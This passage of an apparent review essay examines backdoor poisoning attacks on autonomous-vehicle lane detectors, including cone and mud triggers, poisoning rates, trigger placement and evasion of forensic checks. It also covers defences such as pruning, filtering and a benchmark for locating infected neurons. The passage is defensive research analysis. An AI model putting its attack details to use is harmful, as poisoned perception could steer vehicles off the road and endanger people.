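α = arccos [ (**g** · **t**) / (|**g**| |**t**|) ]

Suppose the vehicle is at the bottom centre of a TuSimple image, at (640, 720), with x counted from the left and y from the top. The true lane runs straight ahead and its boundaries end at (600, 320) and (680, 320), so G is (640, 320). The predicted boundaries end at (400, 320) and (480, 320), so T is (440, 320). Then **g** = (0, −400) and **t** = (−200, −400). Their dot product is 160,000 and their lengths are 400 and 447.2, so α = arccos 0.894 = 26.6°.

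The lane points are positions in the image, so this angle is measured in the picture and is not the angle through which the car would turn. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a point 200 pixels from the centre lies about 11° to the side, which is still enough to take a car out of its lane within a few seconds. The measure also leaves out everything between the vehicle and the far ends of the lines, and doesn't distinguish left from right.

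### Results on TuSimple

Han and colleagues chose one detector from each of the four families: SCNN (segmentation), LaneATT (anchors), PolyLaneNet (polynomials) and the row-wise model, which they call UltraFast. They trained versions of each with 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 poisoned images (100 is 2.8% of the training set). They tested every network on 50 clean images and on the same 50 with the trigger inserted. The table gives the average rotation angle, in degrees, on the triggered images after poison-annotation.

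| Detector | No poisoned images | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | Average, 20 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 1.2 | 22.3 | 22.5 | 22.9 | 23.3 | 24.6 | 23.1 |
| LaneATT | 0.9 | 24.6 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 26.3 | 25.4 | 25.7 |
| UltraFast | 0.8 | 15.8 | 17.2 | 19.6 | 19.0 | 20.8 | 18.5 |
| PolyLaneNet | 3.1 | 23.4 | 23.8 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 24.6 | 24.0 |

The column without poisoned images is a control. Those networks had almost the same angles with the cones as without them, so the errors come from the poisoning rather than from an unusual object on the road.

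Twenty poisoned images, 0.55% of the training set, produced most of the effect, and using five times as many added only 0.8 to 5 degrees. Limiting the share of data from any one supplier would therefore not help much unless the limit were extremely low.

On clean images, the angle never differed by more than 0.2 degrees from that of the network trained without tampering. With 100 poisoned images, the share of correctly placed lane points fell from 94.4% to 92.6% for SCNN and from 89.8% to 87.8% for PolyLaneNet, and hardly changed for the other two networks. A developer would be unlikely to notice these drops, because they have no untampered version of the same network for comparison.

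For clean-annotation, Han and colleagues selected 100 images of left-hand bends and 100 of right-hand bends by hand. The average angles on triggered images were between 21.3 and 30.3 degrees for turning left-hand bends into right-hand ones, and between 21.3 and 34.9 degrees in the opposite direction. UltraFast had the smallest angle under poison-annotation but the largest, 30.3 degrees, in the left-to-right version of clean-annotation. This larger angle does not show that clean-annotation is the stronger attack, because its target is a different false road.

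All these figures are averages over 50 images, with no measure of spread. An average of 18.5 degrees could come from a moderate error in every image, or from an error of 37 degrees in half of them and none in the rest. Han and colleagues say they inspected all the clean-annotation test images and that the attack worked on most, but they don't give a number.

### The 96% success rate

The introduction of the paper claims a success rate of about 96% with less than 3% of the data poisoned. None of the main results gives this figure. The appendix does define an attack success rate. For each boundary in an image, it compares the share of correctly placed points with and without the trigger:

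D = (accuracy without trigger − accuracy with trigger) / accuracy without trigger

The success rate is the share of test images in which D reaches a chosen threshold. Han and colleagues report that the rates calculated this way are very low, and reject the measure because someone has to choose the threshold and because the calculation includes every boundary in the image, although the attack affects only the vehicle's own lane. If D has to reach the threshold for every boundary, a single unaffected line in a neighbouring lane makes a successful attack count as a failure.

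The 96% may be left over from an earlier draft. That draft uses a different measure of accuracy and reports success rates close to 100% for LaneATT and UltraFast over a range of thresholds, and lower rates for SCNN. The published paper does not show how the 96% was derived, and the rotation angles are better evidence.

Liao and colleagues later re-created the attack as a baseline for their own, with its trigger at a fixed place in the adjacent lane. They poisoned 10% of the training images, far more than in the original, and measured success as the share of lane points that landed where the attacker wanted them. Attacks that rotate the lane lines, the closest match to the original, had success rates between 56% and 65% on four detectors on the harder CULane dataset. On TuSimple they tested only attacks that shift the lines sideways or delete them, with success rates of about 90% on three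 detectors and 60% on the fourth, a newer anchor-based network called ADNet.

This is useful support from a separate group, but it qualifies the claim that poisoning leaves clean behaviour unchanged. On CULane, clean accuracy fell by 2.5 to 7.6 percentage points, depending on the detector. A developer who knew a published model's expected score might well investigate a seven-point drop.

### Tests on two vehicles

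Han and colleagues then moved to real roads, using two real cones and two vehicles with different cameras. The vehicles were a development car for Apollo (Baidu's open driving platform) and the small ground vehicle, made by Weston Robot. On a project page with videos, Han, Xu and colleagues describe the setting as a campus and list clean-annotation tests in a car park and on a normal road, each with an untampered network for comparison.

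They also ran all four detectors on photographs of the cones taken from 5 and 7 metres, and the detectors again output wrong lanes. They chose 7 metres because, according to the draft, it is the braking distance at 25 miles per hour. A car at that speed covers 11 metres a second, so a driver who first noticed the error at 7 metres would have no time to react.

The most informative result of these tests is that networks that had learned the trigger from cones pasted into photographs of US highways also responded to real cones on a campus, seen through other cameras. An attacker would therefore not need to know the victim's roads or camera exactly.

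The tests are much weaker evidence of how often the attack works. Han and colleagues show examples and videos but don't report the number of runs or the failure rate, and the driving examples in the paper all use SCNN. The cones were always in the same place relative to the lane, and Zhang and colleagues later criticized such attacks for ignoring changes in viewpoint, weather and light. The crash shows that false lane lines can steer a vehicle off the road if nothing else in the system overrides them, but not how likely a particular car is to crash.

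### Defences against the altered images

Neural Cleanse and STRIP need output classes, so Han and colleagues did not try them. Against the clean-annotation attack they tested a median filter, a defence Quiring and colleagues proposed in 2020. The filter replaces the pixels that determine the small image with typical values from the surrounding pixels, which should remove whatever the attacker hid there. In the example Han and colleagues show, the cones were still visible after filtering.

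This contradicts the 2020 paper, which reports that its defence stops every variant of the attack, including those by an attacker who knows about the defence. One example is not enough to refute that claim, and Han and colleagues don't explain why the filter failed. Developers don't have to resolve the disagreement, because switching to area scaling removes the weakness, though it makes processing somewhat slower.

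A defender can also detect the altered images. The pixels that affect the shrunken image lie at regular intervals, so changing them leaves a regular pattern, and a defender who knows the two image sizes can calculate where that pattern should appear in the frequency spectrum. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, detected between 99% and 100% of images in which the attacker had replaced the whole picture. Detection was harder when only a small area changed. Han and colleagues replace one entire road scene with another, so their images should be easier to detect, although two road scenes have more in common than the unrelated pictures in the 2023 tests.

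An even simpler check is to save the shrunken images and inspect them. Han and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that annotation firms inspect the original files because shrinking happens inside the training software. A developer can change that practice. None of these measures would stop poison-annotation, which doesn't involve shrinking.

### Fine-Pruning on a lane detector

The other defence they tried was Fine-Pruning, which removes the neurons that are least active on clean images. They applied it to a layer of 1,024 neurons in SCNN, between the feature extractor and the part that passes information across the image. The table gives the share of correctly placed lane points for the network infected through poison-annotation.

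| Neurons pruned | Clean images | Triggered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.4% | 70.5% |
| 100 | 94.5% | 70.3% |
| 200 | 93.6% | 70.3% |
| 300 | 88.2% | 67.1% |
| 400 | 77.7% | 63.4% |

The values in the last column stayed near 70% until the network began to fail on clean images as well. A successful repair would have raised them towards 94%. The result for the clean-annotation attack was similar.

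The lane detector also had less spare capacity than the classifiers of 2018. Pruning could remove more than two thirds of a layer in those classifiers with a 4% loss in clean accuracy, while SCNN lost six percentage points of accuracy after 300 neurons, or 29% of the layer, were pruned. If most neurons help find real lanes, a backdoor has few idle neurons to use, and a method that looks for idle neurons will miss it.

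The experiment doesn't establish where the backdoor was. It may have shared neurons with ordinary lane detection, been spread over so many neurons that removing some made no difference, or depended mainly on another layer. The published figures cover only pruning, not the fine-tuning that is supposed to follow. Han and colleagues had the trigger, so they could have compared each neuron's activation with and without the cones, but they don't report doing so.

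## 2024–2026: Triggers that survive movement, weather and inspection

In the 2022 tests, the two cones always stood in the same place relative to the lane. As a car approaches a cone, the cone grows in the camera's picture and moves down and outwards. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a cone 70 centimetres tall is 35 pixels high from 20 metres away and 100 pixels high from 7 metres. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues published BadLANE, an attack designed to work despite these changes. Liao and colleagues presented another, DBALD, in 2026 at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference. DBALD is also designed to hide the trigger from anyone who inspects the training images.

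### Why a fixed trigger weakens

Zhang and colleagues re-created the cone attack on TuSimple, with the cones in the same position in every poisoned image. They then altered the test images in eight ways, changing either the trigger or the simulated weather. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on LaneATT for both the cone attack and their own. The attacker aimed to move every lane line 60 pixels sideways, and the ASR is the percentage of lane points that ended up in the intended place.

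| Test condition | 2022 cone attack | BadLANE |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 94.2 | 94.4 |
| Trigger in another position | 55.3 | 86.5 |
| Different shape | 85.1 | 94.4 |
| Different viewpoint | 64.1 | 94.4 |
| Different size | 92.7 | 93.0 |
| Sunlight | 51.4 | 92.0 |
| Shadow | 52.4 | 94.1 |
| Rain | 78.6 | 93.8 |
| Snow | 60.3 | 92.4 |
| Average | 70.5 | 92.8 |

The two attacks work equally well when conditions don't change. On this detector, changing the cones' size hardly affects the cone attack, but changing their position or the lighting affects it a great deal. This would be expected if the cones always appear in one spot and under similar light during training, because the network can then fit the poisoned images by reacting to that pattern in that spot, without learning to recognize cones in general.

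The comparison may be slightly unfair to the original attack. Han and colleagues' networks did react to real cones photographed from two distances on a campus, although nobody counted how often they failed to react.

### A trigger without a shape

Zhang and colleagues wanted a trigger that looks much the same from any viewpoint, so they chose mud. They extracted the range of browns from pictures of mud and added a ragged cluster of brown pixels to each poisoned image, varying its shape and position at random. Because only the brown is consistent, the network learns to react to a sufficient quantity of it. A splash on the road or dirt on the camera lens should then activate the backdoor. Ten pictures of mud that were not in the training data activated it about as well as the artificial clusters.

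A trigger's lack of a fixed shape doesn't help with sunlight or snow, which change the colours. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a second network to generate triggers that already include the effects of different conditions. They used meta-learning, in which a model practises on many small tasks so that it can adapt to a new one from few examples. The generated triggers should affect the lane detector's internal features in the same way as mud seen in conditions such as rain or strong light.

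They also trained versions without each part, and the results suggest that each does roughly the job it was designed for. Leaving out the generator lowered the average ASR under changed weather and light by 5 to 10 percentage points, depending on the detector, but made little difference when the trigger moved or changed shape. Also replacing the shapeless mud with a fixed brown square lowered the average ASR in those cases by a further 13 to 21 points.

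Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker has access only to the training data. But they train the generator on the features of an untampered detector of the same type as the target, so the full attack also requires at least a good guess about the target's design.

Mud also has a drawback for the attacker, because lenses eventually get dirty in ordinary driving. A developer who drove the car through a muddy winter might well find the backdoor by accident, but would be unlikely to come across two traffic cones in an odd arrangement. Tests on TuSimple's clear highway images would not reveal the problem, and Zhang and colleagues do not test how often ordinary dirt, wet leaves or brown lorries activate the backdoor.

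### The four target errors

Han and colleagues had measured how far the predicted direction of travel turned away from the true one. Zhang and colleagues object that a large angle doesn't show that the attacker got the intended result. They define four specific errors instead, each a rule for rewriting the annotation of a poisoned image:

- **Vanish** (disappearance): the list of lanes is empty.
- **Straighten**: each line keeps its first few points and then continues straight on in the same direction, so that a bend looks like a straight road.
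- **Rotate**: each line turns about its starting point by a fixed angle.
- **Shift** (offset): every point (x, y) becomes (x + β, y) for a fixed number of pixels β.

Success is then the share of points that match the rewritten annotation,

ASR = Σᵢ Cᵢ* / Σᵢ Sᵢ*

where Sᵢ* is the number of points in the false annotation of image i and Cᵢ* is the number of those that the network predicts to within 20 pixels. For a true point at (600, 400) and a shift of 60, the target is (660, 400), and any prediction between about 640 and 680 counts as a success. The formula does not work for the vanish attack, whose false annotation contains no points. Liao and colleagues use the share of lanes that disappeared for that case.

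With the camera described above, a shift of 60 pixels in an image 1,280 pixels wide corresponds to about 0.4 metres on the road at a distance of 7 metres. At 30 metres, it corresponds to about 1.8 metres, which is half the width of a typical lane.

### A failed attack can score 53%

With the shift attack, BadLANE's average ASR was 92.8% on LaneATT, 91.7% on UFLD v2 (the successor to the row-wise model), 83.4% on PolyLaneNet and 95.2% on RESA, a segmentation network related to SCNN. The cone attack averaged between 67% and 72% on the same four models, but the cones almost certainly don't work that often.

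The results on PolyLaneNet give reason to doubt it. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of BadNets, with a white square in the corner of the image as the trigger. On PolyLaneNet its ASR was between 52.6% and 52.9% in all nine conditions. A working backdoor would be unlikely to succeed equally often with the square in its usual place, moved elsewhere or seen through snow. It is much more likely that the network never learned the backdoor and that correct lane lines already score about 53%. When the same attack was meant to make lanes disappear from PolyLaneNet's output, its ASR averaged only 9%. The lowest scores on the other three detectors are also between 51% and 53%.

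At first sight, such a high floor is odd. The target is 60 pixels from the true line and the tolerance is 20, so a correct line should miss every target point. The answer probably lies in the TuSimple scoring rule. As Sato and Chen (2022), in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, write it, the accuracy of a line is

(1/|H|) Σ tpᵢ, summed over all heights i in H

where H is the set of heights at which the rule samples the image, and tpᵢ is 1 if prediction and annotation are within 20 pixels of each other at height i. But a lane line does not cross every height. It ends near the horizon and may leave the picture at the side. If the software counts a height as correct when both the prediction and the annotation have no line there, those heights are free points. Suppose there are 50 heights and the line is present at 24 of them. An untouched, correct prediction then misses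 all 24 shifted points, agrees on the 26 empty heights and scores 52%.

This explanation is an inference from the numbers. Other descriptions of the rule do not allow free points. Tabelini and colleagues, describing PolyLaneNet, divide by the annotated points only, and *A Keypoint-based Global Association Network for Lane Detection* (2022) likewise divides by the number of points in the image. Under that version, a failed shift attack should score close to zero, but it did not.

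As a rough check on the floor, the shift scores can be rescaled to run from 0 to 100, assuming that 53% means no effect and that the network's clean accuracy is the most an attack can achieve. They can then be compared with the vanish scores, which seem to have a much lower floor. The table's figures are percentages averaged over the nine conditions.

| Detector | Cones: shift, reported | Cones: shift, rescaled | Cones: vanish | BadLANE: shift, reported | BadLANE: shift, rescaled | BadLANE: vanish |
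|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 70.5 | 41 | 40 | 92.8 | 95 | 97 |
| UFLD v2 | 70.9 | 42 | 41 | 91.7 | 91 | 91 |
| PolyLaneNet | 67.3 | 39 | 34 | 83.4 | 84 | 93 |
| RESA | 72.4 | 44 | 47 | 95.2 | 97 | 97 |

The rescaled figures are close to the vanish scores in nearly every row. The two differ by up to 25 points for BadNets and a third older attack, so the rescaling is an aid to interpretation, not a measurement. After rescaling, the cone attack on LaneATT fails completely in sunlight, although its reported score falls only by about half, from 94% to 51%. BadLANE's lead over the cones is also larger than the reported averages suggest.

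When the trigger changed position, BadLANE's ASR on UFLD v2 fell to 71.5%, which by the same reading is less than half of the possible effect. This is a weakness because the mud trigger was meant to work despite changes in position, among other things.

### Straightened and rotated lines

The scores for the straighten attack are almost useless for judging whether an attack worked. BadLANE scored 93.3% on LaneATT, and the three older attacks scored 93.2%. On PolyLaneNet the cones did slightly better than BadLANE, 87.3% against 87.0%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the target may simply be easy, or that the correct and the straightened lines may overlap. The second explanation is surely the main one. When Tabelini and colleagues fitted straight lines to the true lanes in TuSimple's test images, the lines were 96.2% accurate. Most of the roads are nearly straight, and the remaining difference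 falls within the scoring tolerance, so a network with no backdoor would pass for a successfully attacked one. Zhang and colleagues selected images with curved lanes for poisoning, but that evidently wasn't enough to separate the two.

The rotation attack's target angle was only 4.5°. A line running straight up the picture has to be about 250 pixels long before that rotation moves its far end by 20 pixels, the scoring tolerance, so points nearer the car match the target even without an attack. BadLANE scored 91% to 95% on three detectors but 67% on PolyLaneNet. The white square scored 60% on PolyLaneNet, though it had no visible effect on that network in the shift test. Zhang and colleagues suspect that rotated lines need more complicated polynomials than PolyLaneNet can easily learn. They also found that larger angles weakened the attack, while larger shifts made hardly any difference.

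Reporting the attack success rate (ASR) of an untampered network as a control would have avoided most of these difficulties. This rate is how often the network's output matches the attacker's target by chance, and neither Zhang and colleagues nor Liao and colleagues report it.

Even a well-scaled ASR only measures how lines are detected in an image, not how the car drives. Sato and Chen point out that nobody has justified the 20-pixel tolerance, and that the rule gives a line two lanes away the same weight as the one beside the car. In their simulated attacks on untampered detectors, they found no statistically significant relation between lane accuracy and how far the car strayed from the centre of its lane.

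### One percent of the images

Most of BadLANE's results come from networks trained with 10% of the images poisoned, or 363 TuSimple images. With 1%, or 36 images, the average ASR for the shift attack was 74.1% on LaneATT, 84.7% on UFLD v2, 66.8% on PolyLaneNet and 88.2% on RESA. Zhang and colleagues call these rates high. Measured from a floor of 53%, they range from a little over a third of the possible effect on PolyLaneNet to about 80% on RESA, a much wider spread than in the raw rates. This is still a serious result for 36 images. Poisoning more than 5% of the images raised ASR only slightly.

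Clean accuracy did not reveal the backdoor at any of these levels. At 1%, all four detectors scored within about a point of their untampered versions, and at 10%, the largest drop was 2.1 points, on PolyLaneNet.

### 180 runs of a toy vehicle

Zhang and colleagues also ran an infected LaneATT network on a JetBot, a small open-source robot car, and let it follow a straight stretch of miniature road indoors at 1 km/h. They counted an attack as successful if the car left its lane. They made 20 runs for each combination of three settings (ordinary indoor light, the camera tilted down by 30°, and bright light) and three scenarios.

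| Scenario | Ordinary light | Camera tilted down | Bright light | Lane departures in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 5% | 5% | 10% | 4 of 60 |
| Mud stickers on the road | 95% | 90% | 90% | 55 of 60 |
| Dirt on the lens | 85% | 85% | 75% | 49 of 60 |

This experiment includes a count of the failures, unlike the 2022 tests on full-size vehicles. It also avoids the problem of the floor, because a vehicle either leaves its lane or doesn't, and the 60 runs without a trigger show that the infected network could normally drive the course.

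The experiment did not test an untampered network against the same mud. This matters most for mud on the lens, because dirt covering up to a tenth of a camera's lens might throw off a lane detector with or without a backdoor. Some of those 49 departures could therefore have happened without the backdoor. The stickers were the size of a sheet of A4 paper, which is large for a miniature road, and at 1 km/h the vehicle moves only 28 centimetres a second, so each one stays in the camera's view for a long time. The result shows that mud can activate the backdoor through a real camera and send a vehicle out of its lane, but it is weak evidence of how a car would behave at 100 km/h.

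### Placing the trigger where the network is sensitive

BadLANE puts its mud at random. Liao and colleagues argue that this wastes poisoned images, because a network learns a trigger better in some parts of the picture than in others. To find these parts they compute for each pixel (i, j)

M(i, j) = Σ꜀ |∂L/∂x(i, j, c)|

where L is the lane detector's training loss and the sum runs over the three colours c. A high value means that a slight change in that pixel changes the loss a great deal. They look for the patch of road surface with the highest values, using a different part of the loss for the vanish attack than for the rotate and shift attacks. (The resulting map shows sensitive places in an image, and does not help to locate neurons.)

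A diffusion model, which produces an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, then paints a little mud or a traffic cone into the chosen patch. Such models tend to damage the area around the patch, warping lane markings or leaving half a car, so Liao and colleagues penalize changes to the markings and surroundings during generation.

The attacker needs more knowledge to use the map than to carry out the cone attack, because they have to compute the map on a network of the same design as the victim's. Liao and colleagues tested how much the matching design matters on CULane. The shift attack on RESA had an ASR of 69.4% with triggers placed at random, 71.5% with a map from a different detector, LaneATT, and 76.9% with RESA's own map. An attacker who guesses the wrong design therefore loses most of the map's benefit, but most of the attack's effect remains.

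Placement mattered less on LaneATT. BadLANE's ASR for the same target was 54.2%, painted-in mud at random positions reached 68.5%, and using the map to place the mud raised this to 74.2%. Most of the gain over BadLANE on LaneATT therefore came from the more realistic trigger, whereas on the other detector, where BadLANE already had 68.2%, almost all of it came from the placement. Liao and colleagues report an average improvement of 10.87 percentage points over earlier attacks. DBALD's lead over the best earlier attack on each detector and dataset ranges from 0.8 to 17 points.

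### CULane against TuSimple

In networks infected with DBALD, the attack success rate, averaged over the target errors, was between 81% and 95% on TuSimple and between 67% and 76% on CULane, which includes crowded streets. Liao and colleagues conclude that CULane is harder to attack, but comparing the shift attack's results with the same networks' clean accuracy suggests a different reading.

| Detector | CULane: clean accuracy | CULane: ASR | TuSimple: clean accuracy | TuSimple: ASR |
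|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 74.2 | 74.2 | 95.7 | 91.6 |
| ADNet | 82.4 | 68.2 | 96.6 | 72.1 |
| SCNN | 68.8 | 68.7 | 92.3 | 91.3 |
| RESA | 77.4 | 76.9 | 96.7 | 94.3 |

On CULane, three of the four networks placed lane points at the attacker's target about as often as they found the true position in clean images, so the lower ASR mostly reflects that these detectors are worse at finding lanes in city traffic. Only ADNet seems to resist the attack. It does so on both datasets, and Liao and colleagues don't establish why.

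These clean accuracies are not comparable with published results on CULane, because Liao and colleagues apply the TuSimple point score to both datasets, while CULane's official measure is an F1 score based on overlapping bands. The floor may be lower on CULane, since a version of their shift attack with a very small trigger scored only 32% there.

The vanish attack has a different problem on CULane, because when a detector already misses many lanes, the attack will seem to have removed them. On SCNN, all five attacks in the comparison scored between 72% and 76%, even the white square in the corner.

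With 1% of the images poisoned, DBALD's shift attack still had an ASR of 64.3% on LaneATT and 68.2% on RESA. Liao and colleagues report that this 1% was 177 images, which implies that they trained on about 17,700, a fifth of CULane's training set.

### Real photographs

Liao and colleagues tested their infected LaneATT network on 100 photographs of two types of real cone, taken by day and night in four closed-road settings. The shift attack's success rate was 57%. It fell to between 45% and 49% when they added artificial rain, blur or obstructions to the photographs. On 50 photographs of real mud it was 62%.

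It is hard to judge how alarming the 57% is because Liao and colleagues do not say whether it is a share of photographs or of lane points, or which dataset the network was trained on. If it is a share of photographs, a backdoor learned from computer-painted cones works on real ones more often than not, but if it is a share of lane points on TuSimple's scale, it is barely above the score of a failed attack. They also give no figure for the same roads without cones. The test covers more settings than the toy vehicle did, but it uses still images, so the network was not steering a vehicle.

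Darkness seems to weaken the attacks modestly. On CULane's night scenes, the ASR with mud was 5 to 7 points lower than in normal light. The ASR with cones fell slightly less, presumably because cones remain easier to see. Much of the drop again comes from the detectors' own weakness, as RESA's clean accuracy fell by 7 points at night.

### What an inspection would find

Liao and colleagues ran three forensic tools on the poisoned images to test whether a developer could spot them. The tools are classifiers meant to distinguish computer-generated pictures from real photographs, and none was made for road scenes or backdoors. The best one flagged 59% of BadLANE's poisoned images on CULane and 36% on TuSimple, but only 2.7% and 0.2% of DBALD's. The other two flagged fewer than 2% of DBALD's images on either dataset.

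Those low detection rates reflect the tools' limits as much as the attack's stealth. The best tool also flagged only 2.6% of the CULane images with a plain white square in the corner, which anyone would notice. It looks for traces of image generators, and a pasted square has none. A generative network produces BadLANE's triggers, which may be why they were detected. DBALD's penalties do seem to make its triggers harder to detect, since the detection rate rose from 2.5% to 12% or more when Liao and colleagues removed either one.

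They also gave 100 poisoned images to Qwen2.5-VL, a model that takes both images and text, and asked it to identify visual anomalies. It flagged 6% of those with cones and 3% of those with mud. Much stronger models have appeared since its release in early 2025, so these figures are a poor guide to what such a check would find at the end of 2026. The task was also strange, because a cone or a patch of mud on a road is not an anomaly and a reviewer would be right to let it pass.

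Both attacks leave an anomaly in the annotations, because they redraw or delete the lane lines of every poisoned image. Neither tries to hide this, as the clean-annotation attack of 2022 did. Anyone who overlays the annotation on the image will see lines 60 pixels beside the paint, or a road with clear markings and no annotated lines. When 10% of a dataset is poisoned, a random check of 50 images will almost certainly find at least one poisoned image. When only 1% is poisoned, a small check could miss them all, as with the cone attack. The forensic tools and the vision-language model examined only the images, so DBALD's claim to stealth holds for the trigger but not for the poisoned example as a whole.

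Liao and colleagues also consider accidental activation. They found cone-like shapes in only 129 clean images and mud-like textures in none, and they kept their generated triggers visibly different from anything in the clean data. They report a false-positive rate of 8.2% on clean TuSimple images, but it isn't clear whether this means that the backdoor was activated or only that an ordinary object resembled a trigger. If the backdoor was activated, about one clean image in twelve would set it off, and routine testing should find it.

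### Fine-tuning and pruning

Both groups tried the two simplest repairs, in each case on LaneATT infected with the shift attack.

Fine-tuning on clean data weakened both attacks a little. Zhang and colleagues report that BadLANE's ASR fell by 3.5 points after 25 passes through the data and by 7.4 after 50. Measured from the floor of 53%, the 7.4-point drop is just under a fifth of the attack's effect. For DBALD on CULane, 50 passes lowered the ASR from 74.2% to 63.7%, a drop of between a seventh and a quarter of the effect, depending on where the floor lies. Neither group reports clean accuracy after fine-tuning, so it is unknown whether fine-tuning reduced it. BadLANE's ASR was still falling after 50 passes, and Zhang and colleagues list this decline among the attack's limitations.

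For pruning, both groups removed neurons from the last convolutional layer of LaneATT's feature extractor, which has 512.

| Attack and dataset | Neurons pruned | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadLANE, TuSimple | 0 | 95.5% | 94.5% |
| | 50 | 90.6% | 92.5% |
| | 75 | 90.4% | 92.3% |
| | 100 | 79.3% | 83.9% |
| | 125 | 30.1% | 62.4% |
| | 200 | 0% | 7.0% |
| DBALD, CULane | 0 | 74.2% | 74.2% |
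| | 50 | not reported | 73.7% |
| | 400 | 21.2% | 15.9% |

With BadLANE, clean accuracy fell faster than the ASR at every step up to 125 neurons removed. Removing 75 neurons lowered clean accuracy by 5 points and the ASR by only 2. By the time the ASR dropped below 53%, the network no longer produced usable lines, so the low values at the bottom of the table do not mean the network was repaired. DBALD showed broadly the same pattern. These results agree with Han and colleagues' finding that in SCNN the backdoor still worked after ordinary lane detection had failed.

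As with SCNN, the results don't establish where the backdoor is. Both groups pruned a single layer, and neither explains how it chose the order of removal for the neurons. A backdoor that depended on a few neurons in an earlier layer, such as ones that respond to a certain range of browns, could produce much the same numbers.

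## 2024: A database of networks whose planted neurons are known

Pruning had mostly failed on lane detectors, but the experiments could not show whether the defenders had removed the wrong neurons or whether removing the right ones would also have failed. Settling this requires knowing in advance where the backdoor is. In *BDefects4NN*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors, almost all in image classifiers, in neurons they had chosen, then checked how many of those neurons six methods could find. The best method scored 42% on average, and the average across all six was 18%.

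### Judging a defence by its outcome

A large comparison by Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, covers 20 attacks, 32 defences and 11,492 pairings of the two, but still judges each defence only by its outcome. It uses five measures: clean accuracy, the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered images that return to their correct class, and two scores that combine these. One of the combined scores is the defence effectiveness rate,

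DER = [max(0, drop in ASR) − max(0, drop in clean accuracy) + 1] / 2

Suppose one defence prunes only the five infected neurons in a network, and another prunes those five along with 300 harmless ones. If both lower the ASR from 99% to 1% and clean accuracy by 4 percentage points, each has a DER of (0.98 − 0.04 + 1)/2 = 0.97.

That is reasonable if the only aim is a working network, but it is not enough for a developer who has to explain what was wrong with the network or wants to reuse some of its layers. Wu and colleagues provide a tool that displays how much a known trigger changes each neuron's activation, but they had no list of infected neurons to check a defence's choices against.

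### Planting a backdoor in chosen neurons

Xiao and colleagues start with a classifier trained without tampering and rank the neurons in each layer by their contribution to its output. The contribution of neuron k is the change in the output f(x) when its activation Aₖ is set to zero:

cₖ = |f(x) − f(x with Aₖ = 0)| ≈ |Aₖ · ∂f/∂Aₖ|

With the approximation on the right, they don't have to run the network again for every neuron. They average the result over clean images of the class the attacker wants the network to output.

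Next, they choose which neurons to infect. VGG-16, one of their four network designs, has 4,224 kernels and therefore 2⁴²²⁴ possible sets, so they use only four sizes. A "narrow" set has one or two neurons in each layer, and "small", "middle" and "large" sets have 5%, 10% and 20% of each layer. For each size, they work down the ranking so that no two sets share a neuron. In a layer of 512 neurons, the first small set contains roughly the top 26, the second the next 26, and the twentieth the least important ones. This gives 20 small, 10 middle and 5 large sets. They also form 20 narrow sets by keeping only the first one or two neurons in each 5% slice.

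They then train the backdoor into one set at a time. For three of their four attacks, they continue training on poisoned images but update only the chosen neurons and the final classification layer. For the fourth, SRA, they instead train a separate small network to recognize the trigger, put it in the place of the chosen neurons and cut its connections to the rest.

Finally, they check that the backdoor depends on the chosen neurons by masking them, which means setting their outputs to zero. They keep the network only if the ASR falls by more than 50 percentage points. Combining four attacks, four designs, three datasets and 55 sets gives 2,640 candidates, of which 1,654 passed. The pass rate was 71% on CIFAR-10, 66% on German traffic signs and 52% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes compared with CIFAR-10's ten. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a network with more classes has fewer spare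 neurons.

More than a third of the candidates failed, although the attacker's training could alter only the chosen neurons and the last layer. Some may never have learned the backdoor properly. In others, the last layer may have learned to recognize the trigger from the outputs of unaltered neurons. Discarding these networks makes the list of infected neurons more reliable, but it also limits the database to backdoors that can be switched off through one known set of neurons.

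According to the project's page, BDefects4NN's *Database Organization*, each entry contains an infected network and a list of its infected neurons and their contributions to the backdoor. Test images containing the trigger are stored alongside. The collection takes up about 100 gigabytes. The page links to only one of the collection's 48 directories and some test data, and readers must email the author for the rest. Xiao and colleagues presented the work in 2025 at ICSE, a major software engineering conference.

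### The weighted Jaccard index

A score for localization has to penalize both missed neurons and false accusations. The ordinary Jaccard index does this by dividing the number of neurons that two sets share by the number that appear in either. Xiao and colleagues add weights, because some infected neurons matter more to the backdoor than others. Let S be the set of infected neurons, M the set that a method names, and rᵢ the share of neuron i in the total contribution of all infected neurons when the trigger is present. The weighted Jaccard index is

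WJI = |S| · Σ rᵢ / |S ∪ M|, summed over the infected neurons that the method named

Suppose a network has ten equally important infected neurons, so each rᵢ is 0.1, and a method selects ten neurons, three of them correctly. The rᵢ values of those three sum to 0.3, and multiplying by 10 gives 3. The two sets together contain 17 different neurons, so the WJI is 3/17, or 17.6%. Xiao and colleagues found nearly the same average, 17.64%, for the six methods on CIFAR-10.

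If those three neurons carried 60% of the backdoor's effect instead of 30%, the WJI would be 10 × 0.6/17, or 35%. The index is also stricter than a count of correct neurons. With equal weights, a method has to get about six of ten neurons right to score 42%, and nine of ten to score 82%.

### Six methods on CIFAR-10

Four of the six methods came from research on backdoors. Fine-Pruning looks for neurons that activate weakly on clean images, Neural Cleanse reconstructs the trigger, ANP tests sensitivity to weight changes, and CLP looks for unusually large weights. The other two came from software testing. One, deepmufl, alters the network and observes which test results change. Xiao and colleagues wrote the other, SLICER, to represent an idea behind several older tools, that the neurons contributing least to clean outputs are the most suspicious.

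The table gives the average WJI, in percent, over the four network designs. The last row, which I added, is the approximate score for picking neurons at random, with the right number in each layer.

| Method | Narrow | Small (5%) | Middle (10%) | Large (20%) | Average | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLP | 81.8 | 39.1 | 27.5 | 18.8 | 41.8 | 6 seconds |
| ANP | 34.3 | 39.1 | 36.7 | 34.2 | 36.1 | 6.5 minutes |
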